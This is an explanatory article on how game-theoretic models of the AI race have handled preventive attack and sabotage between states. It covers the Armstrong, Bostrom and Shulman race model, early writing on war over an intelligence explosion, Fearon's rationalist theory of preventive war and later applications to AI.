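# Preventive attack and sabotage in models of the AI race

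## The race between developers and the move its models left out

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be first to build a very powerful artificial intelligence, because they expect whoever finishes first to gain most. Researchers have studied such races since the early 2010s with small mathematical models. In most of these models, competitors decide only how much safety to give up for speed. But a state that expects to lose could also hack the leading project, cripple its computers or bomb its data centres. Analysts have gradually added that possibility, and they disagree about its effect. The threat of attack might hold every competitor back or start a war, and several analysts doubt that a government would ever carry it out.

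### Basic terms

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would go well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence could be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs.

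An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated AI research could bring years of advances within months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of such an explosion, describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. If the loop runs fast enough, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does in an ordinary industry. Rendall and colleagues note sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

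A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. States today answer to no higher authority. Rendall and colleagues think a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could change that and put itself at the top of a hierarchy.

Rivals who believe this have a motive to strike. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whether or not the rival plans to attack, such as wrecking a data centre because its owner might be unbeatable in two years. A preemptive attack is a first blow against a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike, such as firing on missiles that seem ready to launch. Many writers on AI say "preemptive" when they mean preventive, and game theorists use the word in another way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses "Preemption"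 for an outcome in which two states race because each fears that the other will arrive first, though neither attacks the other.

Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a rival's AI project, by cyber or other means, short of open military force. The victim may not know whom to blame, or even that anyone caused the failure. A missile strike on a data centre leaves much less doubt about either, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Either kind of attack can be preventive. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) uses "preventive sabotage" for the response at the centre of one 2025 proposal for deterrence between AI powers.

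### The standard race model

Much of the later work starts from the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper as an eight-page technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but they also make its AI less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

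A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, while if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, so when μ is 10, a team gains little by skimping on them. When μ is close to 0, skimping decides the race, and every team drops all its precautions.

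The last step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

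The same kind of reasoning applies to a team that knows only its own capability, x. When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second-ranked team. Safety is capped at 1 in each row below.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
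| Its own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

Two teams are enough to show how the last row works. Suppose the leader has capability 0.7, the follower has 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses safety 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and scores 0.1. To beat that score, the follower must cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which makes its victory worth just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen safety 0.7 instead, the follower could have won with safety just under 0.4. That is worth more than the 0.35 it would expect from letting the leader win, so it would have cut its safety to overtake.

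So the leader wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 would have let it take every precaution, while a lead of 0.1 would have raised the risk to 80 percent.

Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might deal out, with μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
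| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend trust-building, shared technology and joint projects. More teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. For example, at μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

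The result on information surprised the modellers. The race is safest when teams know nobody's strength, not even their own. Whether it is better for them to know only their own strength or everybody's depends on the other parameters. In the table, open knowledge is never worse than private knowledge. But when μ doubles to 2, with two teams at full enmity, the risk is 0 percent under ignorance, 33 percent under private knowledge and 42 percent under open knowledge. Under private knowledge, the winner gambles only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak and quickly becomes rare as μ grows, whereas under open knowledge the top two teams need only be close to each other in strength.

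It is unclear how well these models describe real developers. In a comment printed in *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, Miles Brundage wrote that a simple race model of this kind is probably too simple to fit reality well and is mainly useful for probing assumptions. He doubted that safety and capability always conflict, since customers may reward careful firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for the idea that weakness leads to risk-taking. In its laboratory game, participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. Because this result comes from people playing a game, it applies only loosely to AI laboratories and governments.

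### What the players cannot do

The payoffs in the 2013 model are abstract. The value of 1 for success could represent profit or national power, and enmity could represent commercial rivalry or hostility between two states. Later authors have used both interpretations. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats the teams as firms. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a separate race model in which participants either pay for precautions at each step or ignore them and move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has teams in such a race share a fixed benefit "from the AI market".

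Other modellers replace the teams with countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call the Armstrong model foundational but object that it does not account for the incentives behind players' investment decisions. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and the harm to a state from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning.

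These changes add detail to the stakes but leave the available moves much the same. A player can speed up or slow down, but it cannot interfere with the other player's project. In the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses for safety and the laggard races to overtake it, which is the most hostile thing a laggard can do in their model. They list seven possible extensions, including more players, private beliefs and domestic politics, but not attacks. The omission is reasonable in a model of commercial competition, since firms seldom use violence against each other. It is harder to defend when the players are nuclear-armed states and the prize may be lasting dominance.

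Leaving out preventive attack and sabotage also lets the model treat a lead only as a source of safety. In the formula Δ/e, a bigger lead always means more safety. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), reaches a similar view without the mathematics. If making an advanced AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is ready, a developer far ahead can spend the six months, but one in a close race might lose the lead to someone less careful by doing so. A comfortable lead could also allow a developer to use a safe system that runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Bostrom adds that the frontrunner might use the time to achieve enough global coordination to block less desirable AI permanently. A rival government might well see that last possibility as a reason to act before the frontrunner achieves it.

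In the two-team example, the follower's expected payoff is 0.3 if it stands aside. Suppose, going beyond the 2013 model, that it could damage the leader's project without any loss to itself, cutting the leader's capability from 0.7 to 0.1. The follower would then lead by 0.3 and win with safety 0.6, doubling its expected payoff to 0.6. A weaker attack that cut the leader's capability only to 0.4 would leave the two teams level. Neither would then take any precautions, and the risk of disaster under the model's formula would be 100 percent.

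An option to attack can therefore change three things in a race model. One is the value of the prize. If rivals will fight to deny it to the winner, its value falls by the damage from their attacks and from any retaliation that follows. Bostrom's 2014 book already touched on this. The summary in *Superintelligence 28* lists less damage from conflict over the race among the benefits of collaboration.

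The possibility of attack also affects a project's chance of reaching the prize. In the Armstrong model, having the highest score is enough to win. Once players can attack, the leading project also has to survive until it finishes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses games in which the United States and China can attack.

When rivals can attack, being ahead may not make a player safer. A longer lead gives the leader more time for precautions, but it also gives rivals a stronger reason to strike while they can. A leader who expects an attack may hide its progress, or hurry through the most dangerous stage instead of using its lead to take precautions.

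## Early writing on war over an intelligence explosion, 2005 to 2024

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong wrote about AI and military power before they built the 2013 race model with a third author. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) is about a dispute over regulation. Several authors wanted governments to slow AI down so that people had time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat this, and some cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's paper examines how generally intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong then set out the military argument in *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2011 abstract for a longer paper.

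### How a short lead could disarm a nuclear power

Ordinary advances in weapons seldom upset the balance between leading militaries. In Shulman and Armstrong's example, a state with slightly worse drones than its rivals can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to defend itself or deter an attack.

In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario of an intelligence explosion, a state gains sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses it to speed up research. Rivals that are only months behind could be many technological generations behind until they have intelligence explosions of their own. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap this large was much more likely than a single-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

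The argument depends on how much AI speeds up military technology, as a simple formula that is not in their abstract shows. If the leader is L years ahead, AI speeds up military technology by a factor of a, and a generation of weapons normally takes T years, then the follower is La/T generations behind. Suppose a generation takes ten years and the lead is six months. If AI speeds nothing up, the follower is a twentieth of a generation behind. At ten times the normal pace, it is half a generation behind, and its nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack. At 100 times the normal pace, it is five generations behind.

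Even a tenfold speed-up is a bold forecast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At exactly ten times, the leader would need to be years ahead rather than months. Such leads have existed. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. With a tenfold speed-up, the four years between the American and Soviet tests would have amounted to four generations. But Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had helped shorten that gap, and Britain had taken part in the project openly.

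Shulman and Armstrong expected that if the leader kept its lead, it could secure a lasting monopoly on military power, with far less spending and far fewer deaths than the United States would have faced in keeping its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

By the same reasoning, states have more cause to agree on limits on AI than they had with nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat, because deterrence is stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. But as soon as someone develops an AI capable of an intelligence explosion, every state is in danger, either from an accident or from the developer's dominance. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, however, because AI research needs no rare radioactive materials, only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to watch both throughout each country. Punishment might also come too late. States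 can impose sanctions on a country that has secretly built a bomb, but a country that has secretly had an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand them.

Anyone who means to stop a violator therefore has to do so before the project finishes. Shulman and Armstrong did not draw this conclusion in their abstract, nor did they say that a state falling behind would attack. They expected distrustful states to push their own research harder and bring it under government control. They also suggested that a power with a decisive advantage from early AI might use it to enforce safety rules on later work.

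### From racing to bombing

Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005) had already described a war to prevent superhuman AI. De Garis, an AI researcher, called such machines "artilects" and predicted that they would divide humanity into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who think the risk to the human species is too great. He expected the Terrans to attack while they still could, in a war that would kill billions. The two sides fight over whether anyone should build artilects, whereas the states that Shulman and Armstrong described want the technology for themselves.

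*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 account of a discussion he heard at West Point, the US military academy. Cadets and staff considered whether the US government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. In Chalmers's account, nobody suggested stopping the foreign power as well.

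The economist Miller (2012) raised the possibility of war over an intelligence explosion in *Singularity rising*. He wrote imaginary speeches in which an American president gives orders about China's AI project. He later posted several of them in the online discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the original version of Tomasik's essay.

The president's orders depend largely on how well American spies can see the Chinese project. In one speech, the project has only twenty software engineers, so the CIA will probably fail to penetrate it. Mutual inspection would not help, because each side would show the other a fake programme. The president therefore tells the generals to proceed quickly. In another, the Chinese will finish a few months before the Americans, but their project is large enough for spies to have found it, and the president orders it bombed immediately. To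 prevent retaliation, the president will tell China that the American team is working on undetectable submarines, and will promise to treat the Chinese extremely well afterwards if they do not strike back.

In the last and most extreme speech, American spies know that China is about to activate its AI but cannot find the project. The president therefore orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs, expecting China to retaliate in kind. American researchers estimate a 20 percent chance that the Chinese AI would wipe out humanity. With China gone, they could spend a decade making their own AI safe.

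These speeches are fiction and offer no evidence of what a real president would do, but they show how much the decision depends on beliefs that nobody could check at the time, such as the 20 percent figure. The promise to treat China well is weak because China could not enforce it once the United States had become unbeatable, a difficulty that political scientists call a commitment problem.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a leader far enough ahead could take control of the world without fear of retaliation, so little would restrain it from doing so. A rival that foresees this may find no better option than to start a war earlier. The essay adds that the leader might also attack if new technology favoured offence and the rival seemed likely to develop something destructive. Tomasik had similarly argued that a country that led the world in nanoweapons would have an incentive to attack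 everyone else "before the tables turned". Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Tomasik recommends, had already contrasted nanotechnology and AGI with nuclear explosives, which had produced a stalemate.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The idea that a leader might attack to stay ahead is older than the AI race. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened a nuclear first strike on the industry behind any new nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Bostrom names two prominent supporters of threatening or launching such a strike: the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted an ultimatum that would lead to world government, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a surprise attack.

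The United States tried a gentler approach in 1946 with the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and put uranium, thorium and nuclear technology under an international agency. In return, the permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block action against its own violations. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

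The American government never adopted preventive war. In 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, officials rejected it in NSC-68, a policy paper for President Truman, partly because they judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia.

In comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), readers of Bostrom's chapter argued over whether the United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons had given it a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

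Bostrom thought that conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm, even during the American nuclear monopoly. But he expected greater technological superiority to reduce that harm. He imagined a country that could disarm all others by pressing a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged, and thought such a country would find a first strike far more tempting. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about how the holder of a superintelligence would behave.

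It is also weak evidence about the state that is behind. The United States was the leader and already had the bomb. A state losing an AI race would have to attack before it had superintelligence, with its existing weapons and perhaps against a nuclear power. The Soviet Union before 1949 is a closer comparison. It responded to the American lead by spying and building its own bomb, but it had little chance of reaching American laboratories with an attack.

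### When a government would notice

Bostrom expected governments to treat a promising AI project as a security matter once they understood it. They would probably nationalise projects on their own territory. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects by espionage, bribery, threats or conquest. If it failed, it might destroy them, especially if the host country, unlike the United States or China, lacked an effective deterrent.

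In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for superintelligence projects. He thought they would start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving soon. They could track the leading project by watching the few with the most resources. Enforcing a general ban would require much wider surveillance, because many small groups could make some progress. Bostrom wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, though researchers would leave traces in papers, conferences and online forums.

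He also saw several ways for agencies to miss the danger. A secret project could pose as ordinary software development, and only a slow expert reading of its code would expose it. The decisive breakthrough might come without warning. Officials might avoid a subject associated with hype, and companies might lobby to protect a profitable business. Even a correct warning might not persuade political leaders. Several physicists had to work hard to get the Manhattan Project started, and Roosevelt remained sceptical of it even when it was running at full scale. Bostrom concluded that a total intelligence failure was possible, particularly if the breakthrough came early.

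Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls this view politically naive. He objects mainly to the assumption that technology firms are not already tied into the national security system. Events have supported his doubts about the forecast of prompt nationalisation. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, yet private companies still build the leading American systems. Governments can evidently take an AI race seriously for years without seizing domestic projects, and might be just as slow to attack foreign ones.

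### Data centres as targets

Bostrom's remark about personal computers did not hold for the most advanced systems. By the early 2020s, developers trained these in large data centres, which are visible to satellites and vulnerable to missiles. Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green had already included the use of force in a wider discussion of safety in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019). They pointed out that making one AI safe does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. One group of solutions in their survey would prevent anyone from building AGI, through a ban or other means. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support the claim that states might strike each other's data centres.

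Another group of solutions relies on the first superintelligent AI to prevent anyone from creating another. This might protect the world from a careless developer, but rivals would have the same reason to strike early as they would if a frontrunner planned to block other AI permanently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument about leads to a much larger audience with his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He compared the effect of superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of a few decades routed Iraq's large army and lost few soldiers. He thought superintelligence could open a comparable gap within a few years. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because the leader might learn to locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers and to shoot down any missiles that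 survived. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first, with much tighter laboratory security and a lead long enough to allow time for safety work. He doubted that a treaty could replace the lead, since each side would be tempted to break it and race ahead. A Chinese official who accepted his account of superintelligence would have good reason to stop the American lead from growing.

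### Denying power and enforcing a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, also proposed bombing data centres, but to enforce a ban on large AI training runs rather than to win the race. In an essay for *TIME* in March 2023, he called for the ban to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to track advanced chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He expected superhuman AI built under anything like the conditions of the time to kill everyone, whoever built it, which would leave a country nothing to gain by winning the race.

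Whether the attacker continues its own project helps distinguish such an attack from one meant to deny power to a rival. Miller's president bombs China and continues the American AI project, whereas a government that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would have shut down its own large training runs first.

The difference also affects how the threatened state can respond. If others enforce a ban on everyone, a country can stop to avoid attack without falling behind, because its rivals have stopped too. If a rival only wants to stay ahead, a country that stops accepts permanent weakness, so it may do better to hide its project or finish it sooner. A threat made to enforce a ban is therefore more likely to make the country stop, as long as it believes the ban also binds the states making the threat.

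That belief might be hard to create. Yudkowsky's proposal covers countries that never signed the agreement, and such a country might see an airstrike as an attempt by stronger powers to keep it weak. Leaders can also have both motives. In Miller's last speech, the president justifies the attack by the danger that Chinese AI poses to humanity, then admits to being willing to deceive China for an American victory even if the Chinese AI were just as safe.

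### Why the models left attacks out

The 2011 abstract contains the argument that a leader could disarm its rivals, along with a plan for a formal model. The model covers the number of competitors, random variation in development times, the trade-off between risk and speed, and how strongly competitors want the first AI to be safe, whoever builds it. Neither this model nor the 2013 model includes attacks. The modellers therefore knew about the military side of the problem, but they did not explain why they left it out.

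Shulman and Armstrong's models addressed accidents. The two worried that a disaster would harm everyone while the benefits of being first went to the winner, and a game about safety levels is enough to study that problem. Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, so none can fall behind during the race and decide to strike. A model of preventive attack needs at least one more stage, in which a team sees that it is losing and can act before the leader finishes.

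Such a model also needs estimates, which nobody had, of the chance of finding a project, the chance of disabling it, the length of the resulting delay and the damage from retaliation. Miller could change all of these from one speech to the next. A modeller could have left them as unknowns and studied how the result depended on them, as the 2013 paper does with enmity, but each unknown would have made the equilibrium harder to find.

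Caution about publicity may have played a small part. A friend warned Tomasik that discussing an AI arms race openly might lead governments to start one sooner. Tomasik thought the risk was modest, since popular films had already made powerful AI familiar, and governments that thought ahead would have more time to negotiate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman still published a race model, so this worry can hardly explain why their model lacked attacks.

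The missing mathematics already existed in another field, where Fearon had published a formal account of preventive war in 1995. His account was based on the commitment problem that undermines the promise in Miller's speech.

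## Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that can foresee its likely result should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Yet wars still happen, even between leaders who seem to have weighed the likely losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational states from reaching such a deal. He set aside leaders whose biases make them misjudge a war, and leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer the losses.

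### Why a peaceful deal should exist

In Fearon's simplest example, two players can agree on how to divide $100 or go to war over it. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning works for other odds. If state A would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose the equivalent of a share c of the prize by fighting, whoever wins, then both prefer any division that gives A between p − c and p + c to war. This range widens as c grows.

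Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that states could still draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser might refuse to honour the draw.

### How bargaining fails

Fearon found two main explanations for the failure of bargaining. One is private information. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not simply tell them they were wrong, because Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan, and explaining how Japan planned to win might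 have spoiled the plan.

The other explanation is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when the states agree on who would win. Suppose one state is rising and the other declining. The rising state would like to avoid a war while it is weak, so it offers generous terms. But once it is strong, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority will hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore attack now, even if it never expects an invasion, because, as Fearon writes, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

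In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, without attacking either country. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks the fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He does not think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

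The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight early.

### The condition for preventive war

A short calculation based on Fearon's set-up shows when a declining state would fight. It expresses the cost of war as a share of what is at stake, as Powell does.

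Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The declining state would win a war with probability q now and q′ in any later period. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, less a share d that the fighting destroys. The states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. The whole stream of prizes is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ = 0.9.

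If the declining state fights now, it expects q(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole prize this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer it just enough to prevent a war. Those offers are worth q′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) next period and δ times as much today, so waiting is worth at most 1 + δq′(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The declining state fights if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for war:

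(q − δq′)(1 − d) > 1 − δ

Here are three cases with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.4, so that the right-hand side is always 0.1:

| Later chance of winning, q′ | Share destroyed, d | Value of fighting | Most it can get by waiting | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.20 | 1.36 | 0.284 | War |
| 0.36 | 0.2 | 3.20 | 3.59 | 0.061 | Peace |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.036 | Peace |

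In the first case, the declining state would need 2.84 times this period's prize to make up for its coming weakness, but the rising state can offer at most the whole prize. In the second case, 61 percent of the prize is enough.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 40 to 5 percent, but in seven equal steps instead of one. With d = 0.2, the rising state can keep the peace at every step by offering the declining state a share of the prize, starting at 68 percent. Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by avoiding war. An intelligence explosion would leave little time for such offers.

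Powell traces preemptive war to the same cause. Fearon had compared preemptive war to a meeting of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who holds fire gives the other the chance to shoot first, which is a sudden shift in power.

Whether nuclear weapons favour peace depends on how soon the shift in power comes. In the third case in the table they seem to, because a war that destroys nine-tenths of the prize leaves little to win. But if δ = 0.9 describes a wait of a year, δ = 0.99 describes one of about five weeks. The left-hand side is then 0.035 and the right-hand side 0.01, so the declining state fights even a war this destructive. If it waited, it would soon have only a 5 percent chance of winning an equally ruinous war, and the rising state could leave it with almost none of the prize.

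The result also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's main version of the model, the declining state makes them, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. It then fights only if (1 − d)(q + δ(1 − q′)) > 1, so it never fights if war would destroy half the prize or more. The first case still leads to war, but only barely, because the left side is 1.004.

Neither version allows war to be worse than losing everything, because d cannot exceed 1. Fearon's original model does allow this, since it treats the losses from war as a fixed amount, which can be larger than anything the state hopes to win. Leaders who thought nuclear war worse than submission would not start one, however fast their country was declining.

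Laboratory evidence supports the main predictions. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage version of the game in which the rising player makes the offers. The declining player started fewer wars when the power shift was smaller or when the rising player could make binding promises. High costs of fighting almost eliminated war, as long as the rising player's first offer was large enough. The theory is harder to test on real wars because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, it depends on how leaders expected their power to change, which is much harder to measure than the power they had.

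Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may attack to end the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race that required ever more spending could similarly tempt a state to attack.

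### Delaney's application to AI

In September 2025, Oscar Delaney applied Fearon's two explanations to AI in the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* He concluded that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of preventive war before one state develops superintelligence.

AI creates plenty of private information. Satellite images can help analysts estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but they don't show which algorithms run inside them or how capable the resulting systems are. Delaney expects rivals' capabilities to become harder to judge as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies inside the leading project would reduce this uncertainty.

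Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. Normally, a country that breaks a treaty loses trade and military partners, which gives it some reason to keep its word. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear these penalties. He thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence is more than 50 percent likely to gain this advantage. He adds that rivals would not need to fight if the winner could guarantee that it would share its wealth and leave them alone.

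Readers of the essay disputed the size of the shift. One, who had investigated the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent. Another expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, so its military uses would alarm rivals no more than the gradual spread of computers did.

Under the inequality, this disagreement can determine whether the declining state fights. Suppose its chance of winning will fall from 40 to 5 percent if the rival gains a decisive advantage and will otherwise stay the same. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the state fights if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above about 27 percent. It would therefore fight if it accepted Delaney's estimate but not if it accepted his reader's. If war destroyed nine-tenths of the prize, it would not fight in either case.

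Delaney suggests two remedies. More openness about AI capabilities would probably help states agree on their relative strength, though he warns that it could also alarm a state that had not realised how far behind it was. He has more hope for ways to make promises binding, but thinks they would be very hard to create. For example, better lie detection might show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty, and a superintelligence might refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rendall and colleagues also list new ways to make binding commitments as a possible benefit of AGI. But rivals would have to trust these methods before the leader became unbeatable, and some depend on the same advances that rivals fear.

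Fearon describes an older remedy, in which a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. In classical balance-of-power politics, for example, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make gains of their own. The leader of an AI race could similarly give rivals access to its best systems or to the chips that run them, though this would shrink its lead.

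### Games about promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) built a set of games about whether a country close to a decisive advantage could reassure its rivals. Using the United States as their example, they ask how it could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival.

The players are State A, which is developing powerful AI, and its rival, State B. State A is one of two types. A restrained A gains nothing from trampling B, while an aggressive A gains an amount V. State A knows its own type, but B knows only how likely each type is. The game has three steps:

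1. Chance determines A's type, and A chooses a signal of restraint with a cost of m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to trample B. If it does, B loses an amount L, which is larger than c.

If A does not trample B, neither side gains or loses anything, apart from any cost of the signal.

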